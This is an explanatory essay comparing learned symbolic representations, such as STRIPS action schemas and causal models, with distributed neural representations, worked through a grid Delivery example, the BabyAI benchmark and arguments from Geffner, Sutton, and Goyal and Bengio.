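# Learning symbolic representations, learning neural representations, and combining the two

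## Two kinds of learned representation, and an example problem

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system takes in raw data and automatically finds a useful way to describe it (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). Engineers used to design such descriptions by hand. A photograph, for example, arrives as an array of pixel values. Two photographs of a white dog in different poses can have very different pixels, while a white dog and a white wolf in the same pose can have very similar ones. A program that separates dogs from wolves therefore needs a description that is similar for different pictures of dogs.

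Inside a neural network, the description is a vector, a list of numbers whose individual meanings nobody decides beforehand. A learning system can also produce statements in a formal language, whose grammar and rules of meaning (its semantics) somebody fixed before learning began.

Suppose a robot moves around a grid of cells, collecting packages. In a formal language, one fact about its situation might be written as `at(package1, cell3)`. Here `at` is a predicate, the name of a relation, and the whole expression is an atom, a predicate applied to particular objects. A set of such atoms is a symbolic representation of the situation. A neural network trained on the same task might encode the same fact as small shifts in several hundred numbers, most of which also shift when the robot or package 2 moves.

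### How a network comes by its vectors

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To train one to steer the robot, a researcher collects examples that pair a situation with the right move. The network computes outputs for a small batch of examples, and an error function E measures how far those outputs are from the right moves. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule backwards from the output to the input to compute the gradient ∇E, which lists how fast the error would rise as each weight increases. The training program moves the weights w a small step in the opposite direction, w ← w − η∇E(w), where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this with fresh batches until the average error stops falling. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because a small batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the examples.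 The examples give no targets for the vectors in the middle of the network, so training shapes those vectors in whatever way helps reduce the output error.

The result is usually a distributed representation. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast it with a local representation, which uses one unit of the network for each thing represented. In a distributed code, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things. Distributed codes are often more precise. Suppose 100 units have to encode the position of a dot in a square. If each unit covers one cell of a 10-by-10 grid, a dot that crosses the square from side to side produces 10 different codes. If each unit instead covers a circular zone with a radius of a fifth of the square's width, and the zones are scattered at random so that they overlap, the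 dot passes through about 40 zones. The code changes each time the dot enters or leaves a zone, so the same 100 units yield about 80 codes (ignoring effects at the edges). In general, for n units with zones of radius r, accuracy in a plane grows with nr, compared with √n for a local code.

The advantage holds only while few things need encoding at once, because the code can't distinguish items crowded into the same zone. Hinton and colleagues also describe the binding problem. Suppose some units stand for columns of the robot's grid and others for rows. Packages in column 1, row 4 and column 3, row 2 activate the same four units as packages in column 1, row 2 and column 3, row 4, so the code doesn't preserve which column goes with which row. The expression `at(package1, cell3)` avoids this problem because its grammar keeps the package and its cell together.

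Newer work on neural networks treats the hidden vector as a sum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys a model in which a vector h with m entries equals f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d, where each f is the strength of some property of the input ("mentions a dog") and each w is a direction in the space of vectors. The number of properties d can exceed m, in which case the directions must overlap and reading off one property picks up some of the others. The properties can then be recovered only if few are active at a time and the decoder suits the way they are encoded. For example, a simple nonlinear decoder can recover two rarely active properties from a single number almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder leaves half of the variance unexplained.

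Networks do form codes of this kind for grids and rooms. The standard test is a probe, a simple function that researchers fit afterwards to predict a named property from the vector. *LeWorldModel* is a network that predicts how a scene changes when an agent acts. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports an independent reproduction in which a linear probe on the network's vectors recovered the agent's position with a correlation of 0.998. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports a harder test on language models, in which a linear probe had to use one hidden vector to label each of the 25 cells of a small map as free, blocked or not yet revealed. For Qwen2.5-32B, the probe labelled 97.9% of cells correctly and got the entire map right 79% of the time. Guessing the most common label for each position gets about 61% of cells right and never a whole map. A successful probe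 shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the network uses it. For that reason, Shi and colleagues place it near the lower end of their scale of evidence, where the stronger claims require changing the vector and measuring the effect on behaviour.

The two kinds of representation differ in where their vocabulary and its meaning come from, and in what anyone can conclude from an expression. They need not differ in hardware, since a vector can encode a set of atoms. Hinton and colleagues warned in 1986 against treating distributed codes as an alternative to symbolic schemes. They preferred to see these codes as one way of implementing such schemes in networks, with useful extra properties such as automatic generalization to similar cases.

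### The delivery problem

*Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan* (Geffner, 2021) describes a small example problem called Delivery. A robot on a rectangular grid can move to a neighbouring cell, pick up a package if its hand is free, and drop the package it holds. The goal is to bring every package to a target cell.

Such problems are usually written in STRIPS, a language named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes this program, which was designed to plan a robot's actions. Its key design decision was that an action description lists only what changes, and everything else stays as it was. In an earlier logical system, the user had to state every relation that each action left unchanged, for example that the boxes stay where they are when the robot walks. The original program allowed arbitrary logical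 formulas in its descriptions of the world. In the simpler version used today, a state is a set of atoms, and any atom missing from the set is false.

An action schema describes an action with variables in place of objects. Delivery needs three schemas, which follow the version in *Representation learning to act and plan* (Bonet and Geffner, 2026), with the predicates renamed for readability.

| Schema | Requires | Adds | Deletes |
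|---|---|---|---|
| `move(x, y)` | `robot-at(x)`, `adj(x, y)` | `robot-at(y)` | `robot-at(x)` |
| `pick(o, x)` | `robot-at(x)`, `at(o, x)`, `handempty` | `hold(o)` | `at(o, x)`, `handempty` |
| `drop(o, x)` | `robot-at(x)`, `hold(o)` | `at(o, x)`, `handempty` | `hold(o)` |

The atom `adj(x, y)` means that cells x and y are neighbours. No action changes it. Putting actual objects in place of the variables ("grounding" the schema) gives a concrete action a. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, give the rule for applying it: if every atom that a requires is in the state s, the next state is

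s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which means: take out the deleted atoms, then put in the added ones.

Number the cells of a 4 by 4 grid from 1 to 16, row by row, and start in the state

s = {`robot-at(cell3)`, `at(package1, cell3)`, `at(package2, cell9)`, `handempty`},

plus the `adj` atoms. The action `pick(package1, cell3)` requires `robot-at(cell3)`, `at(package1, cell3)` and `handempty`. All three are in s, so the action is applicable. Removing `at(package1, cell3)` and `handempty` and adding `hold(package1)` leaves

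s′ = {`robot-at(cell3)`, `hold(package1)`, `at(package2, cell9)`},

again with the `adj` atoms untouched. Package 2 has not moved, and nobody had to write that down. The action `pick(package2, cell9)` is not applicable in s′, for two reasons: the robot is in the wrong cell and its hand is full. If the robot now executes `move(cell3, cell4)`, the only change is that `robot-at(cell4)` replaces `robot-at(cell3)`. The held package travels along because its position is simply "in the hand". And if the author of `drop` had forgotten to delete `hold(o)`, the same rule would put the package on the floor and leave it in the hand as well. The rule is mechanical, so a mistake in a schema has definite consequences that anyone can work out.

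Planning researchers divide a problem P into two parts, P = ⟨D, I⟩. The domain D contains the predicates and the three schemas, which all delivery problems share. The instance I contains the objects (the particular cells and packages), the atoms true at the start, and the goal, for example `at(package1, cell16)` and `at(package2, cell16)`. A plan is a sequence of concrete actions that leads from the start to a state where the goal holds. The domain is a lifted model because its schemas mention variables instead of particular objects, so the same three lines of the table apply to every instance.

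### Counting states

To see how much that saves, we can count the states. With two packages on a 4 by 4 grid, the robot can be in any of 16 cells. Either both packages lie on the floor, which gives 16 × 16 arrangements, or the robot holds one of the two and the other lies in one of 16 cells, which gives 2 × 16. The total is 16 × (16 × 16 + 2 × 16) = 4,608 states. On a 10 by 10 grid, the same calculation gives 100 × (100 × 100 + 2 × 100) = 1,020,000. With c cells and k packages, the count is cᵏ(c + k), so ten packages on the larger grid give about 10²² states, too many for any computer to list.

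The three schemas do not change, and the instance grows slowly. For two packages, the starting state takes 4 atoms plus 48 `adj` atoms on the small grid, and 4 plus 360 on the large grid. The written description therefore grows about sevenfold, while the number of states grows more than two hundredfold. Geffner notes that compactness also helps with computation, because planning programs use the structure of the schemas to estimate the distance to the goal, and a bare list of states has no such structure. Planning is still not easy in general. Chen and colleagues cite the result that solving problems written in this form is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the worst cases need an amount of memory exponential in the length of the description, though Delivery is far from the worst case.

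The saving also matters for generalization. A learner might train on 4 by 4 grids with two packages and then be tested on a 10 by 10 grid with five, or on a grid where walls remove some of the `adj` atoms. Success there is called structural generalization, which means solving problems with more objects than any in training, or with a different arrangement of them. This is harder than the usual test in machine learning, where the new examples resemble the training examples in size and kind. A model of the dynamics, such as the three schemas, might generalize in this way, and so might a general policy, which is a single strategy for every instance. In Delivery, the policy "go to the nearest undelivered package, pick it up, carry it to the target, drop it, repeat" works provided that the robot can reach every cell.

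If a plain neural network's input has one number for each atom that can change, the small grid needs 51 inputs (16 for the robot, 32 for the packages on the floor, 2 for a held package and 1 for the empty hand) and the large one needs 303, so a network trained on the small grid cannot accept the large one. Some architectures accept inputs of any size, among them graph neural networks, which compute a vector for each object from the vectors of related objects. But a model that accepts a larger problem may not solve it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of mazes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and compared each step with an optimal route. The share of optimal steps fell steadily as the grids grew and as the walls became denser, although the rules of movement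 stayed the same.

### Minigrid, where nobody supplies the vocabulary

Delivery comes with its predicates and schemas, but a learner usually has neither. Geffner presents Delivery as a simplification of Minigrid, a benchmark that doesn't provide them. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built this grid world in *BabyAI* to teach agents to follow instructions. In its hardest setting, the agent starts somewhere in a maze of nine rooms containing boxes, balls, keys and doors. A typical instruction is to fetch the grey box behind the agent, walk to the grey key and open a door. The agent observes only the text of the instruction and the 7 by 7 block of cells in front of it, with three values per cell. One of the doors may need a key of matching colour, which the instruction does not mention. The instructions follow a small grammar that generates about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ of them, too many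 to memorize.

This problem is not hard for an engineer who knows the rules. The BabyAI platform includes a hand-written program that solves every level by keeping a stack of subgoals (find the key, clear the way, open the door), recording which cells it has observed, and searching for shortest paths. The learner must learn similar behaviour without a predicate for "locked" or a schema for "unlock". Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained a network to imitate the hand-written program, using a million demonstrations for each of 19 levels. It reached 100% success on the simplest levels and 77% on the hardest. The network needed about 50,000 to 62,000 demonstrations to succeed 99% of the time even on the level where the agent only has to walk to a red ball among other objects in a single room.

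*BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the gap with three small changes to the architecture, which raised the figure for the hardest level from 77% to 90.4%. The benchmark is still in use. *Minari* (2026), a public collection of training data, has recordings of the hand-written program on every level. *PriorZero* (2026) reports an average return of 0.82 over 18 levels for an agent that combines a learned world model with a language model, against 0.79 for the world model alone. On one level that mixes many kinds of instruction, the world model alone learned nothing useful, while the combined agent scored 0.96. However, that comparison used an easier version of the task, with descriptions of the objects in place of raw cells and ready-made actions such as "go to red ball 1", so part of the vocabulary was supplied rather than learned.

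Geffner was surprised by the early results because the networks had so little to start from, yet behaved sensibly at all. He then asked what they were supposed to be learning, and whether anyone could characterize it mathematically without reference to the network that computes it. For Delivery, the table of three schemas characterizes the dynamics in this way. For Minigrid, the learner is not given such a table, and there are two ways to proceed. A researcher can still require the answer to take that form, and build a learner that searches for the predicates and schemas. Or the researcher can set only the task and the error to reduce, and accept whatever vectors training produces. The positions differ on whether to fix the form of the answer in advance or leave it to the network.

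## The case for learning over a language with known semantics

Geffner thinks researchers should decide in advance what form a learned solution takes. His argument starts from inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs an inductive bias because countless rules agree about a 4 by 4 grid with two packages but disagree about a 10 by 10 grid with five, and training data from the smaller grid are not enough to determine which rule is right. Many deep learning researchers accept that their networks cope badly with this kind of change, and expect that building the right inductive biases into the architecture will solve the problem.

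Geffner replies that this gives a designer little guidance. The phrase is sometimes precise, as when it refers to the functions an architecture can compute, or to changes in the input that don't affect the output, such as listing the same objects in a different order. More often, he writes, it stands for an intuition that nobody has formalized or evaluated separately. His example is a network design based on the idea that only a few objects interact at a time. The phrase "sparse interactions" doesn't specify which interactions are possible or what their effects are, whereas the `pick` schema for Delivery states that picking up a package changes only where that package is and whether the hand is empty.

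Formal languages of this kind already exist, and their designers intended descriptions to be reusable, so that a person who has described one delivery problem can keep most of the description for the next. Their weakness in classical AI was that people had to write everything by hand. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, objects that this doesn't scale. Geffner agrees, but he attributes the problem to the hand-coding, not the languages. Learning researchers have tended to assume that symbolic representations need a human in the loop, so they have learned either no model or a model made of vectors. But schemas don't have to come from people just because they did in the past. Geffner therefore proposes to keep the languages and learn the representations from data.

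Generalization is then supposed to follow from the semantics. Geffner (2022), in *Top-down representation learning for acting and planning*, gives an example. A program received the state graph of a robot in a row of three cells with two packages. The graph has only 45 states, by the formula in the previous section. It records which state leads to which through a move, a pick or a drop, but doesn't describe the states. The program returned three schemas over five predicates it had invented, which Geffner could read as "gripper empty", "robot at cell x" and so on. These schemas are correct for any grid and any number of packages. The rule for applying a schema is the same whatever objects replace the variables, so the schemas make a definite prediction about cell 57 of a 10 by 10 grid, although the training data contained no such cell.

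A definite prediction can still be wrong. Suppose the training graph had contained only one package. The hand is empty whenever that package lies on the floor, so a `pick` schema without the `handempty` requirement would fit every observation, and it is shorter than the true one. On an instance with two packages, this schema would let the robot hold both at once. The semantics lets a learned schema apply to new instances, but only the data can show that the schema is right. *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan* (Geffner and Bonet, 2026) makes the same reservation about general policies. A policy that solves the training instances is expected to solve the rest, and sometimes a person can prove that it does, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

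### McCarthy and Pearl

The idea that a learner first needs a suitable language is almost as old as AI. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) considered a checkers program that improved by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position. He doubted that any program that learned this way could discover an abstract principle of play. He argued that to discover an abstraction, a machine must most likely be able to "represent this abstraction in some relatively simple way".

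McCarthy knew that "nerve nets", Turing machines and ordinary computer programs can all represent arbitrary behaviour. He objected that interesting behaviours are extremely rare among them, and that a small, interesting change in behaviour does not correspond to a simple change in the representation. He compared this to a genetic code made of blueprints, in which a random mutation would usually produce a wart or parts that don't meet. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1986) looks back at Friedberg's experiment in learning by randomly modifying programs, which got as far as moving a single bit from one memory cell to another.

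This part of the argument has become less convincing as a case against neural networks. Gradient descent calculates which small changes to the weights reduce the error, rather than mutating them at random, so it can find good settings even where they are rare. McCarthy's point about reuse remains more convincing. He noted that someone who knows the fact "when two objects collide, they make a noise" can use it to make a noise, to avoid one, to explain one, or to explain why there was none. A procedure for making noise serves only the first purpose.

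Geffner also draws on Judea Pearl, who developed the modern mathematics of causation. Pearl remarked of causal reasoning that finding a needle in a haystack is hard, but that "it helps to know what a needle looks like". Geffner extends the remark to every representation that a system has to learn and combine. A researcher who has chosen a target language knows that the needle is an expression in that language. Bengio also thinks that language matters for abstraction, but he means natural language, which has no fixed rules of meaning.

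### Structural causal models

Pearl's own target language is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model as four things:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- variables V, whose values the model determines;
- one function for each variable in V, which computes its value from some of the other variables, called its parents, and from background variables;
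- a probability distribution over U.

Suppose a delivery robot can hold a package with an ordinary or a careful grip. Let Z = 1 if the package is fragile, X = 1 if the robot uses the careful grip, and Y = 1 if the package breaks. The model is

Z ← U_Z, where U_Z is 1 for half of all packages;

X ← Z, except that in a random tenth of cases the robot uses the wrong grip (X ← 1 − Z);

Y ← 1 if U_Y < b(Z, X), and 0 otherwise, where U_Y is a random number between 0 and 1.

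The function b gives the chance of breakage:

| | Ordinary grip | Careful grip |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile package | 40% | 20% |
| Sturdy package | 10% | 0% |

The careful grip halves the risk of breakage for fragile packages and removes it for sturdy ones. But someone who only watches the robot will see packages break more often in the careful grip, because nine tenths of the packages held that way are fragile, compared with one tenth in the ordinary grip. The breakage rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 18% with the careful grip and 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 13% with the ordinary one.

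The operation do(X = 1) forces the robot to use the careful grip on every package. In the model, it replaces the equation for X with X ← 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Half of the packages are still fragile, so the breakage rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 10%. Under do(X = 0) it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25%. Forcing the careful grip cuts breakage by more than half, even though the careful grip is associated with more breakage among the observed packages.

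The joint probability distribution, a table with the probability of every combination of Z, X and Y, does not contain enough information to work this out. We can write any such distribution as P(Z) P(X|Z) P(Y|Z, X), which matches the model above. We can also write it as P(X) P(Z|X) P(Y|Z, X), which matches a model in which the grip determines whether the package is fragile. In that second model, do(X = 1) gives a breakage rate of 18%. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) makes the general point that two causal models can represent the same joint distribution and still give different results for the same intervention. The knowledge that grips don't make packages fragile has to come from outside the table.

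Counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened otherwise, need even more. Suppose a fragile package broke in an ordinary grip, and we ask whether a careful grip would have saved it. In the model, U_Y must have been below 0.4, and the careful grip fails only below 0.2, so the probability that it would have saved the package is 50%. If we change the model so that a package's luck in a careful grip is drawn independently of its luck in an ordinary grip, every observed frequency and every result of an intervention stays the same, but the answer becomes 80%. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, one can compute such answers only from the structural equations or from properties of them.

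Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, data from passive observation do not determine the effects of interventions, and data from interventions do not determine counterfactuals. More data of the same kind or more computing power doesn't help. This supports Geffner's claim that a learner cannot bypass the language of causal models, since a network that fits the observed frequencies perfectly may still predict the effect of an intervention wrongly. Geffner doesn't exclude neural networks, but wants their architecture and error function to match the causal model they are supposed to find. Pearl's *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021) similarly contrasts "data fitting" with "data interpreting", which uses data to learn about the processes that generated them.

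The same theorem is also a problem for the other half of Geffner's proposal, learning the representation from data. Bareinboim and colleagues call recovering a fully specified model essentially hopeless in many practical settings, so researchers usually supply part of the causal structure themselves. Planning is an easier case because the training data record what happened after each action, and an action is an intervention. Geffner points out that a causal model describes how interventions affect probability distributions, much as a set of action schemas describes how actions affect states.

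### How a small language guides the learner

STRIPS also helps a learner because it can express only a limited range of models of a given size. Delivery needs five predicates with at most two arguments each, and three schemas with two variables each. The predicates and two variables can form 13 different atoms. A schema may require each atom or not, and may add it, delete it or leave it alone, which makes 6 options per atom. Three schemas can therefore take at most 6³⁹ forms, or about 2 × 10³⁰, and about a hundred yes-or-no answers would be enough to single out one of them.

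A learner without schemas could instead fill in a table of what each action does in each state. With two packages on a 4 by 4 grid there are 4,608 states and seven actions (four moves, two picks and a drop), so the table has 32,256 entries, each of which could be any of the 4,608 states. Identifying one table among all the possible ones takes nearly 400,000 yes-or-no answers. On a 10 by 10 grid it takes more than 140 million, while identifying the schemas still takes about a hundred.

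Within this space the learner prefers the shortest description. For action models, Geffner measures length by the number of schemas and predicates and by their arities (how many arguments each one takes). The preference is useful because a short description in this language usually treats many objects alike. One `pick` schema with a variable for the package is shorter than a separate rule for every package, and it also covers packages the learner has never seen. A language without variables doesn't allow this saving, because a rule about package 1 doesn't apply to package 2. Geffner argues that deep learning has no comparable notion of size, and that the "right" biases for a network would be those that lead it to compact, reusable representations of this kind.

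Common planning problems often turn out to have short descriptions. Geffner and Bonet report policies for nine problem classes, each using only two to five features of the state and found by a solver from one to three small training instances. However, the shortest description consistent with poor data may still be false, as in the `handempty` example.

None of this requires the researcher to know facts about the domain, and Geffner uses this to distinguish his proposal from inductive logic programming, an older field that also learns logical rules. In inductive logic programming, the user supplies background knowledge, such as predicates and facts about them, and the program uses it to search for rules that explain the examples. For instance, a user who wanted a program to learn when a robot can reach a cell would typically supply the relation `adj`, which the program in the three-cell example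 above had to invent. Geffner writes that deep learning neither uses background knowledge nor produces any that others could reuse, and he calls this both its advantage and its limitation. His own approach uses none but does produce some. This is more true of learning action models than of learning policies, because the methods for learning policies start from a known domain, including its predicates.

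### Top-down and bottom-up

Geffner calls his approach top-down representation learning because it starts with the choice of a language. He uses "bottom-up" for the usual practice, in which representations emerge from the architecture and the error function. He and Blai Bonet restated the programme, with three targets, in a tutorial at the AI conference IJCAI in Bremen in August 2026.

| Target | What it would be in Delivery | Language |
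|---|---|---|
| Lifted action model | The schemas for `move`, `pick` and `drop` | STRIPS, taken off the shelf |
| General policy | "Go to the nearest package, pick it up, carry it to the target, drop it" | Rules designed for the purpose |
| General subgoals | "Get hold of a package", then "deliver it" | The same kind of rules, with the steps in between left open |

Bonet and Geffner complain that when a learner succeeds 80% of the time on a problem where 100% is possible, current practice offers no good way to tell what it is doing right and what it is doing wrong. The BabyAI results have this problem. Even the improved network failed on some of the hardest tasks, and its score does not show which part of the task it has not learned.

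A language with known semantics can help explain why a learned model scores below 100%. In one experiment that Geffner and Bonet describe, a graph neural network solved 60% of the test instances of Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane. The solution requires chaining two relations together, which a network of that type cannot do. Knowing this, the researchers added atoms for the chained relation to the states, and the network then solved all the test instances. An unexplained score below 100% is less of a concern in tasks such as recognizing dogs in photographs, where nobody can say exactly what a perfect answer would be.

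### Objections

Somebody has to choose the language, and the choice may bring back the human intuition that learning was meant to replace. Geffner replies that, for action models, he uses a language that planning researchers have used for decades, so nobody shaped it to make the learning results look good. It also works for every domain, so a person chooses it only once. For policies and subgoals, he concedes that researchers have to design the language carefully. The set of features available to a policy has grown over time and now includes distances, for example, because problems that involve movement need them. This resembles the cycle of intuition and trial that he criticizes in the design of neural architectures, although logicians can at least prove what each addition makes it possible to express.

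The learning problem may also remain vague even when the language is well chosen. In *Domain Model Learning in AI Planning* (2026), Roni Stern calls learning a symbolic representation for planning "still hard, still ill-defined." Geffner defines the problem exactly, as finding the simplest schemas that reproduce a given state graph. But whoever drew that graph had already decided which situations count as the same state. A robot with a camera has to make that decision itself, and Bonet and Geffner describe the results of learning from images as mixed.

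Critics can also say that the domains are toys. Geffner answers with another remark by Pearl, that toy problems show you whether you are on the right track. Classical planning suits this purpose because each domain has infinitely many instances and a researcher can check exactly whether a learned model or policy is correct. Bonet and Geffner argue that if reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) doesn't work robustly here, it won't work robustly anywhere. That is plausible only if "robustly" means on every instance, whatever its size. Reinforcement learning mastered Go while it was struggling with Minigrid, so a problem that looks simpler to people is not always easier for a learner. Success in classical planning would also be only limited evidence about harder settings, because its actions are discrete and deterministic. Geffner's 2022 list of open challenges included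 continuous actions and time, random outcomes, and images as input.

The most serious worry is that the true regularity may not fit the language. McCarthy met this problem with axioms written by hand. An axiom that birds can fly needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete, and a critic can always think of another. Learning the axiom from data doesn't remove the difficulty if the language can't state the exceptions compactly. In planning, a recent method for learning policies succeeded on 21 problem classes and failed on 14, and Geffner and Bonet attribute the failures mainly to features that the language could not express. They take this as a reason to extend the language, as the Logistics repair did. McCarthy had warned that each such extension makes reasoning harder because the language becomes more expressive. STRIPS came out of this trade-off. The theorem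 provers of 1969 were too slow to reason about actions in full logic, so the STRIPS designers settled for something much more limited.

Bonet and Geffner give a small example on which their own methods fail. An agent consists of two green cells, one above the other, and moves up, down, left or right. The state description says which cells are green and which cells are neighbours. A schema for moving right only has to find two green cells, one above the other, and make their right-hand neighbours green instead. But their learning algorithm, SYNTH, has to identify the cells one at a time, and the condition "green" fits both. The condition "green, with a green cell below it" would identify the upper one, but it mentions the lower cell twice, which SYNTH doesn't allow. A new predicate for "top green cell" would solve the problem for this agent, but the system would have to learn that too, and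 it wouldn't help with an agent of a different shape. DIAS, a neural counterpart of SYNTH, fails on the same example. Its network can identify the cells that change, but the schema it produces cannot express how to select them, because its preconditions can use only the predicates in the state description.

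## The case for letting representations form inside neural networks

Supporters of the opposite position let training determine the vocabulary. They want generalization as much as Geffner does, but they expect it to come from similarity between codes rather than, as he does, from variables in a schema.

### Similar things get similar codes

In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it a little more likely that gorillas do too. A network with distributed codes makes the same adjustment automatically, because learning a fact about chimpanzees changes the weights on the units that are active for chimpanzees, and many of those units are also active for gorillas.

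A small calculation shows the effect. Give each ape a code of six numbers, three that all apes share and three that tell them apart:

| | Shared by all apes | Different for each ape |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gorilla | 1, 1, 1 | 1, −1, −1 |
| Gibbon | 1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, −1 |
| Orangutan | 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 |

The network scores how likely an ape is to like onions by multiplying each number in the code by a weight and adding up the results. All weights start at 0, so every score is initially 0. We then train the network to output 1 for chimpanzees. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, so all six weights rise together and stop at 1/6. The score for gorillas is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/6 = 1/3, though no training example included gorillas.

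Suppose the network is then trained on two more facts, that gibbons and orangutans don't like onions (a target of 0), until it fits all three. The weights settle at 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Chimpanzees now score 1, gibbons and orangutans 0, and gorillas 0.2, which is lower than before but still above the starting point. The shared weights have dropped from 0.17 to 0.1, so the prediction depends less on what apes have in common and more on what is peculiar to chimpanzees. If gibbons and orangutans had liked onions, the shared weights would have risen to 0.3 and the gorilla score to 0.6. With a local code, which gives each ape its own unit, the gorilla score would have stayed at 0 throughout.

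The network ends up with something like a hedged rule about apes, although nobody gave it a predicate for "ape". Concepts can also form gradually in a distributed code, because a new concept is a new pattern over the existing units and can split off from an old one a little at a time. In a local scheme, a learner has to decide at some moment to create a new concept, and then find a spare unit with the right connections. Hinton and colleagues calculate that in a network of a million units, each with ten thousand random connections, the chance that even one unit connects to all six units in a particular set is one in a million.

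How well learning transfers depends on the codes. If two unrelated things have similar codes, learning about one damages what the network has learned about the other. In the example above, a person chose the codes so that the apes would resemble one another. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986), a network found its own codes while learning facts about who is related to whom in two families. But training makes codes similar only as far as that helps with the task, and a reason to treat two things alike in one task may not hold elsewhere.

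### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, uses the history of AI to argue against designing representations by hand. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) he writes that over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. In 1997 a chess program defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by massive search, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go programs had similar success about 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In the 1970s, statistical models of speech beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features.

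In each case, Sutton finds that building in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from search and learning on a larger scale. He concludes that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argues that researchers should therefore stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and build in only the methods that can discover such things.

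Sutton's argument counts less against Geffner than it might seem, because Geffner also objects to hand-coded knowledge, and his learners find their schemas by search, one of the two methods Sutton favours. The chess and Go programs in Sutton's examples also searched over exact game rules that a person had written down. The main disagreement is about objects. STRIPS assumes that the world consists of objects with properties and relations, while Sutton thinks a learner should discover objects for itself. He acknowledges that modern vision networks still build in convolution (applying the same small filter everywhere in the image) and certain invariances. So some built-in assumptions survive scaling, but his essay gives no way to tell in advance which ones will.

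### Goyal and Bengio's inductive biases

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, take a position somewhere between Sutton's and Geffner's. They call bigger datasets and more computing "important but insufficient without additional inductive biases". They describe a bias as "training data in disguise", because a good one can replace many examples. They want to use the architecture and training procedure to build in assumptions about how knowledge is organized.

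One assumption is that knowledge comes in reusable pieces. The rule "If John is hungry, he looks for food" covers one person, but replacing John with a variable makes it cover everybody. The variables in `pick(o, x)` serve the same purpose. Another assumption is that each piece involves only a few variables. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very little yet makes a strong prediction, whereas nobody can find a comparable rule that predicts one pixel of an image from three others. Such simple rules exist only among well-chosen variables, so requiring a network to use them should push it to find good variables.

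Goyal and Bengio use natural language as a guide to what those variables are, supposing that the concepts people reason with consciously correspond roughly to words. They want a simple relationship between the network's vectors and the sentences people would use, but they don't want to force the vectors to match human labels, which makes their demand looser than Geffner's.

Attention is the mechanism that comes closest to a variable. Each item in the input has a key, a vector that works like a name or a type, and a value, which holds its content. A module of the network has a query, and its match with each key determines how much of that item's value the module receives:

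Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A module for picking up packages could have a query that matches any package in the robot's cell. It would then process package 1 and package 57 with the same parameters. But the binding is soft, so if two packages match equally well, the module receives their average, which describes neither. Goyal and Bengio list hard choices and discrete types among the things current attention lacks.

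Goyal, Bengio and their colleagues had put several of these ideas into an architecture called recurrent independent mechanisms. An ordinary recurrent network updates its whole hidden vector at every time step. This design divides the vector among modules with their own weights, which compete through attention for each new input. Only the winners are updated, and the modules then exchange information through a second round of attention. This might help in modelling bouncing balls, for example. Each ball moves independently until it hits another, so one module per ball, with occasional communication, would match the physics. The architecture makes such a division possible but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

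The programme also addresses the causal ambiguity in the previous section, where two models fitted the same joint distribution but disagreed about interventions. Bengio and colleagues trained two models on a pair of correlated variables where A causes B, one model for each causal direction. Both fitted the original data. When the researchers then changed the distribution of A, the model with the right direction adapted faster, because only its account of A had to change. The gap was clearest with roughly 10 to 30 examples, and with plenty of data both models recovered completely. So the speed of adaptation can reveal the causal direction, provided the learner sees the distribution change. Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that it is still an open question how to combine all these biases efficiently in one system.

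### Does a network trained to predict form a model of the world?

The case for letting representations form inside neural networks depends on networks finding structure that nobody labels. Researchers can test this by training a network on sequences from a small world whose rules they know, then looking for those rules inside it. Most of these studies use the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It predicts the next symbol, or token, in a sequence using a stack of layers, each containing several attention units called heads.

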